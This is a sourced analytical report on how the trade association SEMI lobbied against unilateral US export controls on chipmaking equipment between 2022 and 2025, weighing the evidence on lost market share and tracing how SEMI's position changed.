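# SEMI's lobbying against unilateral US export controls on chipmaking equipment, 2022–2025

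## What is SEMI, and which US export controls did it call unilateral?

SEMI is the global trade association for the companies that supply and run chip factories. It was founded in 1970, is based in Milpitas, California, and was formerly called Semiconductor Equipment and Materials International. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chipmaking equipment, the machines that deposit, pattern, etch, clean and inspect chips. The Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make competing machines, had no matching rules at the time. SEMI calls such controls unilateral and opposes them, arguing that they hurt companies operating in the United States while Chinese buyers turn to other suppliers.

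SEMI says on its web page *Trade & Export Control* that controls should be "narrowly tailored to specific national security concerns and applied multilaterally", and that companies should be able to comment before a change takes effect. Its complaint about US-only restrictions depends on foreign availability, which means that a supplier outside the United States offers a comparable product. SEMI refers to recent regulations that expanded unilateral control over "most semiconductor equipment and design software", along with some chips, materials and technology. The page is undated and does not name the regulations. The equipment rule of October 2022 fits the description, but SEMI's formal comments are better evidence of its view of that rule.

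### Members, votes and money

SEMI had more than 2,500 member companies in July 2022, according to its announcement of that year's board elections (SEMI, 2022). Its members include the three large US toolmakers (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) and their main foreign rivals (the Dutch lithography machine maker ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron). Executives of all five companies sit on SEMI's Board of Industry Leaders. SEMI's *Member Directory* lists ASML as a 30-year member and Tokyo Electron as a 40-year member.

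SEMI's members also include Chinese toolmakers. Beijing NAURA Microelectronics Equipment joined in June 2006, according to SEMI's entry *Beijing NAURA Microelectronics Equipment Co.,Ltd*. Its parent, NAURA, is China's largest chip equipment company, according to the market research firm TrendForce (2025), and makes etching, deposition and cleaning machines.

The Board of Industry Leaders is separate from the International Board of Directors, which holds the formal votes. In July 2022, three months before the US rule, SEMI announced that the chief executives of Lam Research and Tokyo Electron had joined the International Board and that NAURA's chairman, Jinrong Zhao, had been re-elected. The board then had 19 voting directors, from companies in Europe, China, Japan, Korea, North America and Taiwan. SEMI's tax return for 2024 still listed Zhao as a trustee. By June 2026, SEMI's *International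 Board of Directors* no longer listed him, though it still listed Li Zheng, chief executive of the Chinese chip-packaging company JCET.

Suppliers have more say in SEMI than chipmakers do, at least on paper. Under SEMI's *Membership Benefits* (2019), only "Corporate" members, which include companies that sell equipment, materials, components and design tools, could vote or hold a board seat. Chipmakers joined as "Associate" members, without a vote. Those with revenue above $2.5 billion paid $22,150 a year, compared with $56,400 to $100,000 for suppliers of the same size. This distinction may have since weakened, as SEMI (2025) announced the election of Tetsuro Higashi, chairman of the Japanese chipmaker Rapidus, to the International Board.

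SEMI gets most of its money from services, mainly trade shows, conferences, technical standards and market research. ProPublica's *Semi*, a summary of the association's tax returns, shows revenue of $62.7 million in 2022, about two-thirds of it from "program services". Revenue reached $108.9 million in 2024, according to the return republished in Siviq's *Semiconductor Equipment & Materials Intl*. That year SEMI spent $28 million on trade shows in East Asia and the Pacific, about a third of all its spending. So SEMI probably has its own business interest in good relations with Asian companies, including Chinese ones, in addition to its members' interests.

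SEMI spends a small part of its budget on lobbying, but that spending grew. According to SEMI's *Frequently Asked Questions*, 30 percent of dues supports advocacy in Washington. Its tax returns report current-year lobbying and political costs of $856,421 for 2022 and $1,808,946 for 2024. Those totals cover every subject SEMI lobbied on, not only export controls.

SEMI's membership limits what it can comfortably ask for. Under a US-only control, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA lose sales that ASML or Tokyo Electron might pick up. A multilateral control removes that disadvantage by also restricting ASML and Tokyo Electron, which are SEMI members too. Either kind can cut off NAURA and other Chinese members as customers. SEMI can ask for narrow controls without offending any of these companies. Asking for allied controls helps some members and hurts others, so one would expect SEMI to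 do it in general terms, without naming the Dutch or Japanese products that a new rule should cover.

SEMI is easy to confuse with the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), a US group led by chip companies. SIA limits charter membership to chip designers and manufacturers headquartered in the United States, according to its *Join SIA*, though foreign chip companies and equipment suppliers can join in other classes. SIA's *Board of Directors* for 2024 included the heads of AMD, Intel, Micron and Qualcomm, but no toolmaker. A profile by the Canadian technology hub ventureLAB, *Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA)*, puts SIA's members at 99 percent of the US chip industry by revenue. The two groups overlap, since Intel, IBM and Marvell are also represented on SEMI's Board of Industry Leaders. But SIA's leading members buy chipmaking equipment, while SEMI's voting members sell it, so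 a statement by SIA is not evidence of SEMI's position.

### The machines and who makes them

Factories build chips layer by layer on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer, repeating much the same steps for each layer. Each step uses a different kind of machine, and few companies make the most advanced machines.

| Step | What the machine does | Leading suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition | Lays a thin film of material on the wafer | Applied Materials, Lam Research (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan); ASM International (Netherlands) |
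| Lithography | Projects the circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating | ASML (Netherlands); Nikon, Canon (Japan) |
| Etching | Removes material where the pattern calls for it | Lam Research, Applied Materials (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Cleaning | Washes off particles and residue between steps | Screen, Tokyo Electron (Japan); Lam Research (US) |
| Inspection | Finds defects and measures features | KLA, Applied Materials (US); Hitachi High-Tech, Lasertec (Japan) |

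US companies are strong in every row except lithography, where ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns. In the other rows, a Chinese factory that loses its American supplier can at least try a Japanese or Dutch one, or increasingly a Chinese one such as NAURA. SEMI's argument about lost market share depends mainly on how often these substitutes are good enough.

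### The rule of October 7, 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, announced the rule in a press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). One part of the rule covered advanced computing chips and supercomputers, and another restricted chipmaking equipment in several ways.

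BIS added a new equipment entry, 3B090, to the Commerce Control List, which sets out the goods, software and technology that may need an export licence. The entry covered certain deposition machines, including some that lay down cobalt. This is a list-based control, meaning that the machine itself triggers the licence requirement.

A second restriction depended on what the Chinese factory made. An exporter needed a licence to send any item under US export jurisdiction, even an unlisted one, to a factory in China that produced chips past any of these thresholds:

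- logic chips, which do the computing, with non-planar transistors (built upward from the surface instead of flat on it) at the 16 or 14 nanometre generation or below;
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, with a half-pitch (half the spacing between repeated features) of 18 nanometres or less;
- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more.

BIS would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories, under a "presumption of denial", and would decide case by case for factories owned by multinational companies. Export lawyers call this an end-use control. For a toolmaker it was broader than the list, because it could block the sale of an ordinary cleaning machine or a spare part if the buyer's factory was advanced enough.

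BIS also began requiring US persons, a term that covers companies as well as individuals, to get a licence to support the development or production of chips at such factories. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains that BIS had traditionally used this power against work on weapons of mass destruction. BIS now judged for the first time that helping to produce advanced chips could amount to supporting such work. The power applies even when no American product is involved, so an American engineer who serviced a foreign machine in an advanced Chinese factory could need a licence.

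BIS also required licences for items used to develop or produce chipmaking equipment. This could restrict trade between SEMI's own members, since a component maker and the Chinese toolmaker buying from it might both be members. A temporary general licence reduced the immediate effect by allowing limited manufacturing work in China on items for use elsewhere.

### Why the rule was unilateral on the day

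A unilateral control is an export restriction that one country imposes while other producing countries still allow comparable sales. By that definition, most of the equipment rule was unilateral when BIS issued it on October 7, 2022. BIS stated that it had "briefed and consulted with close allies and partners", but those consultations did not bind Dutch or Japanese exporters. The Dutch government issued its own equipment regulation in June 2023, and Japan announced licence requirements for 23 types of equipment the same year, as CSIS recounts. EUV machines were an exception because they were already under international control and the Dutch government was not licensing their sale to China.

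The United States can regulate foreign goods without waiting for a foreign government to act. Under the foreign direct product rule, a product made abroad can need a US licence if its maker used US technology, software or equipment to produce it. A separate "de minimis" rule covers foreign products with more than a set share of US content. In October 2022 BIS widened the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing chips, for supercomputers and for sales to 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List, but did not extend it to foreign chipmaking equipment in general. Applied Materials and Lam Research therefore needed a licence to supply certain Chinese factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron could still sell those factories many machines without one, provided the machines did not exceed the set share of US content and no US person took part.

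The Entity List names foreign companies and other organisations that cannot receive controlled exports without a licence, even if the product would not otherwise need one. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments approves additions. The list includes Huawei and, since a later update, NAURA. CSIS points out that US allies have no close equivalent. An addition can therefore also be unilateral in practice, unless BIS combines it with the foreign direct product rule.

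US officials did not dispute that the controls were unilateral. One told Reuters, as quoted by CSIS, that the "unilateral controls" would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". Kevin Wolf, a trade lawyer and former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, accepted in *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2024) that US-only controls are sometimes warranted, but argued that they eventually give US companies and their competitors a reason to develop technology outside the United States. SEMI and the government therefore disagreed less about the economics than about whether Washington should act first and bring the allies along afterwards.

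The word "multilateral" is also ambiguous. Wolf uses it only for controls that governments adopt by consensus in one of four international export control regimes, and uses "plurilateral" for those that like-minded countries coordinate outside them. The Wassenaar Arrangement is the regime that would normally cover chipmaking equipment. Russia is a member, every addition to its control list needs unanimous agreement, and an addition can take up to three years even when nobody objects. If SEMI meant "multilateral" in Wolf's sense, it was asking for something Russia could veto. If it meant only that all the main producing countries should apply the same restriction, agreement among a handful of governments would be enough. SEMI's trade policy page is consistent with both meanings. The broader meaning is more useful for following the dispute, with "plurilateral" for cases where only a few producing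 countries agree.

### Where a lobbying position becomes visible

A US agency usually publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and then issues a final version. BIS can skip the proposal stage because Congress exempted export controls from the normal duty to consult beforehand. It issued the October 2022 rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect at or soon after publication and leaves the comments for later. The restrictions on equipment applied from October 7, those on US persons from October 12, and the rest from October 21. Comments were due 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, when toolmakers had already been subject to the rule for two months. SEMI's general position includes a request about procedure because, once a rule is in force, commenters have to persuade BIS to amend it rather than influence it before it takes effect.

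Public comment letters are much more informative than lobbying disclosures, because in a comment letter an organisation has to say what it wants. In the LD-2, a quarterly report to Congress, a lobbying organisation gives its spending, the subjects and bills it lobbied on, the offices it contacted and the names of its lobbyists. It does not have to say which side it took or divide the spending by subject. An entry for "export controls on semiconductor equipment" would look the same whether the lobbyist wanted the controls tightened, loosened or matched by the Netherlands. A formal comment in answer to a Federal Register notice does not count as a lobbying contact under the disclosure law, so the clearest statements of SEMI's position need not appear in its LD-2 reports.

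## Did the evidence support SEMI's argument about lost market share?

The evidence supports part of SEMI's argument. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers sold much more to the Chinese companies that US rules had largely closed to American suppliers. But US toolmakers' total sales in China kept rising until 2024, and where they lost world market share, Chinese toolmakers gained the most.

### The argument in SEMI's own texts

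SEMI developed the argument in 2020, in response to rules aimed at the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. That May, BIS extended its licence requirements to certain chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with US equipment. A factory in Taiwan or Korea could avoid the rule by buying its machines from non-US suppliers.

In an August 24 statement, SEMI (2020) reported that the May rule had already led to $17 million in lost sales of US products "to firms unrelated to Huawei". BIS had just widened the rule, and SEMI expected foreign customers to respond by calling for the "design-out" of US technology, which means planning production lines that don't need American parts. Global sales pay for much of the industry's US research, so SEMI argued that lost revenue would eventually damage national security too.

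In March 2020, SEMI (2020) estimated that US producers held roughly 40 percent of the equipment market and warned that over $21 billion in sales to factories outside the United States could be affected. The reported $17 million loss is less than 0.1 percent of that $21 billion. It covers only about two months, under a rule that SEMI called relatively narrow, and the statement does not identify the customers or the rivals who gained. The figure is some evidence that buyers react this way, but it gives little indication of how much business was at stake.

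In November 2020 SEMI commented on "foundational technologies", a category that Congress had told BIS to identify and control. SEMI argued that most chipmaking equipment did not belong in that category, because the technology was widely available abroad and US-only controls would fail to contain it. SEMI also preferred controls on particular uses or users to controls on whole technologies.

SEMI's chief executive, Ajit Manocha, repeated the argument in a January 2021 letter to Gina Raimondo, the incoming Commerce Secretary. SEMI said an appendix charting the main types of equipment and materials showed competitive non-US alternatives for "nearly all items". Manocha added that foreign competitors were marketing their goods as "free from US export controls", according to Reuters' *Chip industry group urges Biden admin to review export controls on China*.

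Together these texts make an argument in four steps:

1. Foreign companies make comparable tools.
2. Chinese customers switch to those tools, or design US products out.
3. US toolmakers lose revenue, and so have less to spend on research.
4. China gets its tools anyway, so the control fails.

### A $100 million order under three regimes

In a hypothetical case, the US government blocks a US company from selling $100 million of etching machines to a Chinese factory. The company spends 15 percent of its revenue on research, as does any allied company that could supply the machines instead.

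| Regime | Who gains the sale | Research money | Delay to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| No foreign substitute exists | Nobody at first | US company loses $15 million | Until a Chinese company can build the machine |
| An ally has a substitute and no control | The allied company | US company loses $15 million; allied company gains $15 million | Only the time needed to install and adjust a different machine |
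| An ally has a substitute and matches the control | Nobody at first | US company loses $15 million; allied company gains nothing | Until a Chinese company can build the machine |

The US company loses the same $15 million in each case. SEMI's point about research money therefore applies to any control that blocks a sale, including a multilateral one. A unilateral control differs in that it lets a foreign rival pull ahead and barely delays China.

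The example leaves out that the US company could recover the lost sale. If the chips still have to be made, a factory outside China may order the company's machines instead.

### Were comparable foreign tools available?

SEMI's appendix shows that US companies had competitors in nearly every category, but not that the competitors' machines would do the same job in the numbers China needed. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* describes US companies as the exclusive or dominant suppliers in some categories of deposition, etching and process control, and the October 2022 rule depended on that dominance.

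Market shares also suggest that US tools would have been hard to replace. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, put the US share of world sales in 2024 at 61 percent for deposition tools, 59 percent for dry etching tools and 60 percent for the tools that polish wafers flat. For one deposition method, physical vapour deposition, the US share was 86 percent. A high share does not prove that no substitute exists, but Japanese or Dutch suppliers would have needed to expand greatly to replace US suppliers.

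The Semiconductor Industry Association (2023), which also objected to the rule as unilateral, was more careful on this point than SEMI had been in its summary. It told BIS that foreign companies could replace some US items "overnight" but would need many years to replace others.

The evidence for SEMI's argument is better at China's most advanced factories. Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told Congress that these factories had lost all access to US technology but still received allied machines and servicing. McGuire (2025) writes in *Protecting the Foundation* that this helped them keep operating, add capacity and improve the share of chips that work. His example was the leading factory of Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker. Allied tools were therefore good enough to keep such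 a factory going, though this does not show that they could have equipped one from scratch.

### Who supplied the restricted companies?

The most direct data on switching come from *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an investigation published in October 2025 by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committee used sales records from Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron to count sales to Chinese companies that were on a US restriction list, such as the Entity List, at the time of the sale.

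The three US toolmakers' revenue from those sales fell by 56 percent between fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2024, to $786 million, while the combined figure for ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled. In 2024 ASML sold these companies $2.98 billion of equipment and Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion. The committee concluded that US controls had created an "unlevel playing field", which is very close to SEMI's argument.

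The figures do not show that $4.2 billion moved from American to foreign suppliers. The US decline works out at about $1 billion, while ASML and Tokyo Electron gained at least $2.8 billion. ASML has no US rival in lithography, its main business, so Tokyo Electron's sales are a better guide to the sales US companies might have made. The restriction lists also grew during the period. For example, the US added the memory chipmaker YMTC to the Entity List in December 2022, so later sales to it counted as "restricted" even though earlier ones might not have.

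Putting a company on the Entity List also did not always end American sales to it. BIS listed SMIC in 2020 but kept granting licences to supply it. Two toolmakers applied for 262 licences to supply SMIC or its affiliates between 2021 and 2024, and BIS approved 149, most likely for less advanced equipment.

US toolmakers also found other customers in China. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to companies already on a list fell by about $900 million, but its sales to all companies on a list by February 2025 rose by $2 billion, to $3.7 billion. The committee suspected that some of the new buyers were standing in for the old ones, though it did not accuse Lam or any other toolmaker of breaking the law.

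*Throwing sand in the chips*, a European Commission working paper by Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), examined monthly exports from January 2017 to August 2024. It compared products that the United States had controlled for China with products and destinations that the controls did not affect. It found that the controls raised other countries' equipment exports to China by 66 percent on average, or about $11.45 billion a year. The increase was 139 percent for the European Union and 65 percent for Japan, and became visible after about eight months. The paper found no statistically significant change in equipment exports from the United States.

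This result supports only part of SEMI's argument. Foreign rivals gained, as SEMI had predicted, but US exports did not measurably fall. The foreign gain may also overstate how much Chinese buyers switched away from US suppliers. The study counts Singapore as a third country, although Applied Materials and KLA both manufacture there, so some of the gain may have gone to US companies. And if Chinese buyers stockpiled the controlled types of machine because they expected allied controls next, the study's method would attribute those purchases to the US rules.

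Some evidence supports SEMI's claim that controls also led US companies to lose customers whom the rules did not target. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York report that found a "chilling effect" on US suppliers' dealings with Chinese companies that were not targeted. The affected suppliers did not make up for this by forming new relationships in allied countries.

### Sales in China grew until 2024

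SEMI counts equipment sales by the buyer's region, not by manufacturer. The table uses SEMI's published figures for 2024 and those in SEMI (2026) for 2025. The regional figures for 2023 are calculated backwards from the growth rates.

| Equipment sales, $ billion | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 106.3 | 117.1 | 135.1 |
| China | about 36.7 | 49.6 | 49.3 |
| China's share of world sales | about 35% | 42% | 36% |
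| Taiwan | about 19.8 | 16.6 | 31.5 |
| Korea | about 19.9 | 20.5 | 25.8 |

The largest toolmakers' revenue from China reached $38 billion in fiscal 2024, up 66 percent from 2022, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. TrendForce reported that China accounted for 42 percent of Lam's sales that year, 41 percent of KLA's and 36 percent of Applied Materials', compared with 44 percent of Tokyo Electron's and 36 percent of ASML's. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, by Gregory Allen, found that the three US companies' revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024, though the 2024 figure was an estimate.

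Revenue did not fall in those years, so in that sense SEMI's third step did not happen. A company can still lose market share while its sales rise, if its rivals' sales rise faster. It can also lose growth, if it would have sold even more without the control. SEMI's argument depends only on lost growth, which nobody can observe directly and which rising sales neither prove nor disprove.

The boom was also partly temporary. Allen thinks Chinese factories most likely bought early because they expected tighter rules. In mid-2024 the heads of ASML and the Dutch deposition company ASM International said that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought, and a Lam executive described stockpiling. Some toolmakers instead told the Select Committee that customers elsewhere had cut their spending in 2023, which let the toolmakers ship delayed Chinese orders. On either account,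 2024 is a poor guide to normal demand, so that year's sales don't show that the controls cost US companies nothing.

US toolmakers' sales in China did not collapse after the controls. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA each earned more than 30 percent of their fiscal 2025 sales there, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. Yet China's direct imports of chip tools from the United States fell by more than 34 percent in 2025, to about $2 billion, the lowest since 2017. Imports from Singapore rose to $5.7 billion, and those from Malaysia, where Lam has its largest factory, more than doubled to $3.4 billion.

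US companies had been moving manufacturing abroad for years. CSIS calculated that in 2021 the three companies' equipment sales in China were 1.6 times the value of US equipment exports to China. By 2024 the ratio was 3.1. Industry sources told Allen that the companies originally moved production largely to avoid, legally, controls that applied only to goods leaving US soil. The United States lost manufacturing jobs to Southeast Asia, but the companies kept much of the revenue, so this harm was different from the loss of market share that SEMI emphasised.

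The effect on research is harder to measure. Revenue growth up to 2024 gives no sign that research budgets shrank. But Bonnet and colleagues cite work by Crosignani and colleagues in which US suppliers became less profitable and employed fewer people after their Chinese customers came under controls. Bonnet and colleagues also cite a study in which US suppliers of controlled products innovated less, while the targeted Chinese companies that relied on US imports innovated more. Neither finding is specific to toolmakers.

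Some toolmakers have played down the loss. KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, said in October 2022 that it "doesn't matter that much" if customers avoid China, because they will invest somewhere else. ASML's then chief executive took a similar view of his company's prospects. Analysts who spoke to Fortune (2025) were less confident because Southeast Asia lacks China's factories and consumers. SEMI's figures for 2025 support the toolmakers' view so far: sales in Taiwan and Korea rose by about $20 billion while sales in China were flat. But SEMI attributes that growth to demand for AI chips and memory, which might well have come anyway.

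### Chinese toolmakers took the share

CSET found that Japanese and Dutch suppliers did not gain world market share at American expense between 2019 and 2024 in the tools where they compete most directly. Such gains would be expected if US-only rules mainly helped allied companies. In dry etching, the US share fell by four percentage points, worth about $740 million at the market's 2024 size, but China gained nine points and every other foreign country's share also fell. In polishing tools, the US share fell by seven points and China's rose by eight. In deposition, the US share held roughly steady, while Japan lost more than five points and China gained about as much.

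These are worldwide figures, so they might not show a shift from American to Japanese tools inside China. They also begin three years before the October 2022 rule. The timing does fit SEMI's account in polishing tools, where China's share rose from 1.5 percent in 2022 to almost 11 percent a year later.

Chinese toolmakers have kept growing since. Estimates of their share of the home market differ, but all have risen. The Select Committee gives 6 percent for 2020 and 14 percent for 2023. Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025) reports 21 percent for the second quarter of 2025. TrendForce's *Three Chinese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly Enter Global Top 20* (2026) puts domestic tools at 20 to 30 percent of use and ranks NAURA fifth in the world by sales. In a flat market of $49 billion, each percentage point they gain costs foreign suppliers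 about half a billion dollars a year.

Researchers disagree, even within CSIS, about whether US controls caused this. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich argue that unilateral controls "turbocharged" China's effort to replace American tools, benefiting both Chinese and third-country suppliers. Two US toolmakers, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, paid for that report. Allen replies that China had wanted to replace foreign equipment long before the controls. Its 2015 industrial plan set targets for doing so, and NAURA received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. Allen also found that Chinese toolmakers' research spending grew very fast both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021.

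Both sides can cite the memory chipmaker YMTC as evidence. According to Allen, YMTC began a campaign in 2019 to remove American technology from its supply chain, which occupied more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers. No significant US control applied to YMTC at the time, but it was reacting to US action against other Chinese companies, above all the telecoms maker ZTE in 2018. SEMI was therefore right that controls make customers distrust American suppliers. But customers that leave because they fear future controls will not necessarily return if BIS narrows an existing one.

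China's policy of favoring domestic equipment now hurts allied suppliers too. TrendForce reports that chipmakers in China must buy more than half of their equipment at home when they expand production. China's share of ASML's sales fell to 19 percent in the first quarter of 2026, down eight percentage points from a year earlier. *Japanese chip equipment sales to China fall 10%, as curbs 'backfire'* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Nikkei report that the China sales of Japan's five largest toolmakers fell in the year to March 2026, their first decline. Nikkei attributed the decline to Beijing's promotion of domestic industry. US toolmakers would have lost some business to this policy even if Washington had never acted alone.

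### Did China get its tools anyway?

In its letter to Raimondo, SEMI called unilateral controls "generally ineffective" where comparable foreign products exist. China kept buying foreign equipment, taking 26 percent of ASML's immersion lithography machines in 2022 and 70 percent in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. When the Dutch government restricted the newest models, Chinese factories nearly tripled their orders for an older one that can still make fairly advanced chips, though less efficiently.

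Even so, China's capacity for the most advanced logic chips grew little. The US government estimated that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025. One outside estimate was 800,000, but that depended partly on stockpiled memory. US companies were expected to deploy more than 14 million AI chips at home that year. The controls seem to have slowed China at the leading edge but had much less effect on older chips, which they mostly did not restrict. It is unclear how much of the delay was due to US-only rules, because the Dutch refusal to sell EUV machines also held China back.

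### The same argument supports opposite remedies

If a unilateral control shifts sales to an ally's companies and barely delays China, the United States can loosen its rule or persuade the ally to tighten its own. In its 2021 letter, SEMI leaned towards the second option in principle by proposing a "plurilateral" regime. The Semiconductor Industry Association argued that BIS should persuade allies to match the controls and, if that fails, license civilian sales wherever foreign companies offer a real substitute.

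The Select Committee and McGuire cited the same uneven treatment and argued only for stricter controls. Both urged Washington to extend US rules to Dutch and Japanese machines if those governments would not act. The committee wrote that toolmakers from all the allied countries should bear the "short-term pain" equally.

In the invented example, that moves the parties from the second regime to the third. The allied company loses its $100 million sale, and the US company doesn't regain it. This is a bad outcome for SEMI, whose members include both companies, unless the US company values denying its rival the sale. Loosening the US rule would give the US company a chance at the order, but it would also let China buy the machine.

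In 2020 SEMI preferred narrower controls on particular users, which complicates its argument because controls of this kind left its American members at the greatest disadvantage. The committee and McGuire both found that allies had largely matched the US controls on specified advanced tools for the whole of China. The gap was widest in the rules for particular companies and factories, where the United States blocked far more equipment than its allies did.

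## How did SEMI lobby, and how did its position change?

SEMI urged that US allies adopt the same kinds of controls as the United States. In January 2023 it argued that allies should restrict sales to advanced Chinese factories as a whole and stop their own engineers from supporting those factories. If allies did not go that far, it wanted Washington to license more American sales. SEMI later asked for "targeted" or "coordinated" controls without specifying what an ally should restrict. Meanwhile, its lobbying budget roughly doubled.

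### The comment on the October 2022 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) extended the deadline for comments on the rule from December 2022 to January 31, 2023, the date on SEMI's comment. Because of the extension, SEMI also had to respond to news in late January that the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to restrict chipmaking exports to China. The governments did not publish the details.

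In its comment, SEMI welcomed the agreement but worried that the allies would restrict only specific tools, Reuters reported in *Dutch, Japanese curbs on chip equipment to China may not be tough enough* (Freifeld, 2023). SEMI called such curbs "largely ineffective" unless the allies also agreed to broader controls on Chinese factories that produce advanced chips. It added that the allies needed to keep their engineers and other personnel from supporting those factories.

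An allied list of tools would not match these two parts of the US rule. If Japan controlled only certain advanced tools, the Japanese company Screen could freely sell an ordinary cleaning machine to an advanced Chinese factory and send staff to maintain it, while Lam Research would need a licence to supply the same kind of machine. SEMI warned that advanced production in China could therefore continue with existing machines, Chinese-made machines, uncontrolled foreign items and the help of non-US engineers.

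As a fallback, if the allies' controls turned out weaker, SEMI wanted the United States to grant more licences for sales to Chinese customers without military ties, taking foreign availability into account. SEMI was therefore asking Washington to put US companies under the same restrictions as their foreign competitors, and was prepared to accept either strict or loose ones.

SEMI wrote that US toolmakers had been losing share in China for two years because Chinese companies expected new curbs. It said the losses had sped up since October, with some companies reportedly seeing a 20 percent decline in market share within months. SEMI predicted that billions of dollars in sales would go to competitors in countries not bound by the rule. The 20 percent figure is weak evidence because Freifeld does not name the companies or give their starting share. By SEMI's own account, some of the losses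 also came before the rule.

SEMI had already argued for the same principle in its 2021 letter to the Commerce Secretary, writing that multilateral controls "create a level playing field". But the comment was unusually direct for an association with so many foreign members, because in it SEMI told the US government that two allied countries, home to ASML and Tokyo Electron, were probably about to do too little. Chinese chipmakers had even more to lose from matching allied controls, which would cut their advanced factories off from most remaining foreign suppliers.

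### Cooney's denial

John Cooney, SEMI's vice president for global advocacy and public policy, later defended the filing on SEMI's website, writing that it was not a "deviation or reversal" from the association's belief in free trade. The post is undated, but Cooney probably wrote it within about eight months of the filing. He gives SEMI's membership as more than 2,500 companies, the figure SEMI used when it filed the comment, and by October 2023 SEMI was claiming more than 3,000.

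Cooney did not name the critics or repeat their criticism, but the wording suggests that at least some were members outside the United States. Cooney called SEMI "country neutral" and said that governments in all seven of its regions ask it what local companies think. By Cooney's account, the BIS filing conveyed "observations and opinions" from companies with US operations, much as other associations had done.

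Chinese members are the most likely critics, though the evidence is circumstantial. On February 15, 2023, two weeks after SEMI's comment, the China Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the reported US, Dutch and Japanese controls, saying they would cause "serious harm" to China's chip industry, according to Reuters' *Chinese chip trade group opposes export controls from U.S., Netherlands, Japan* (2023). SEMI had just urged the same allies to go further, and the chairman of the Chinese toolmaker NAURA sat on its International Board. But the association was objecting to the governments' controls, and nothing directly connects its statement to Cooney's post.

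Cooney was right that SEMI had not reversed itself, since it had been asking for allied controls since at least 2021. But "free trade" is a poor name for that position, because a company that believes in free trade would want the American restriction lifted whatever Japan did, while SEMI had treated a wider restriction as one acceptable outcome. Cooney also understated SEMI's role, since the passages Freifeld quotes are arguments SEMI made in its own name about what would work.

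### A shorter statement in October 2023

BIS tightened its controls on October 17, 2023, and SEMI responded the same day with a two-sentence statement. SEMI (2023) recognised that a strong US chip sector was central to the administration's security goals. It also cited "the risks of unilateral and broad controls" and promised to keep evaluating the consequences and reporting them to the administration.

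SEMI made no request in the statement. The Netherlands and Japan had both introduced equipment controls by then, so "unilateral" described the US rules less accurately than it had a year earlier. It still described the restrictions on whole factories and on US persons, which were the gap SEMI had pointed to in January. "Broad" was a separate complaint, because a control can be too broad even when every producing country applies it. In January SEMI had wanted allies to adopt the broadest part of the US rule, and nine months later it listed breadth itself among the risks. Both positions fit its general policy that controls should be narrow and multilateral, but the earlier one emphasized multilateral controls and the later one emphasized narrow controls.

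It is unclear whether SEMI filed formal comments on the 2023 equipment rule or the further rule of 2024. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which is led by chip companies, wrote to BIS on January 17, 2024, complaining that competitors in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Israel and the Netherlands could still send unlisted equipment to advanced Chinese factories. This comment is easy to mistake for SEMI's because Asia Business Daily's headline, *US Equipment Industry Demands Equal Regulation for Allies*, attributed the demand to the equipment industry. SIA's complaint is close to what SEMI had argued a year earlier, but it is not evidence that SEMI was still arguing it.

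### Different advice for Brussels

In January 2024 the European Commission proposed measures to keep sensitive technology from rivals such as China. They included more harmonised export controls, stricter vetting of foreign investment in Europe, and a study of whether European investment abroad was a risk. SEMI's European branch responded on March 4 with a position paper, *Priorities on the European Economic Security Strategy* (SEMI, 2024). The branch represents ASML and the European chipmakers NXP, Infineon and STMicroelectronics, among others.

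SEMI Europe wanted new export controls to be "very targeted" and to address only "clearly identified risks", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Calls on EU to Drop Outbound Investment Screening Effort* (2024). Reuters' *Computer chip group SEMI to EU* quotes the group as saying export controls should be "a last resort for cases with genuine concerns for national security". Controls limited to clearly identified risks would be hard to reconcile with the American approach of blocking almost everything bound for an advanced factory, though neither report mentions SEMI Europe directly warning the EU against copying the United States.

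In the paper, SEMI Europe was more favorable to export controls when the alternative was screening European companies' investments abroad. It called export controls the "primary instrument" for preventing technology leakage and wanted the EU to drop the screening plan. It was especially worried about restrictions on investment between a company and its own subsidiaries, because such investment can also move skills and technology across borders. That July, SEMI Europe published separate recommendations on outbound investment (SEMI, 2024).

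Within the EU, SEMI Europe also argued against unilateral controls, warning that a "multiplication of national export controls" would weaken the EU's system and its single market. It asked for more coordinated European action. The Dutch government had already restricted many of ASML's exports to China under national rules, so this was a practical concern for at least one large member.

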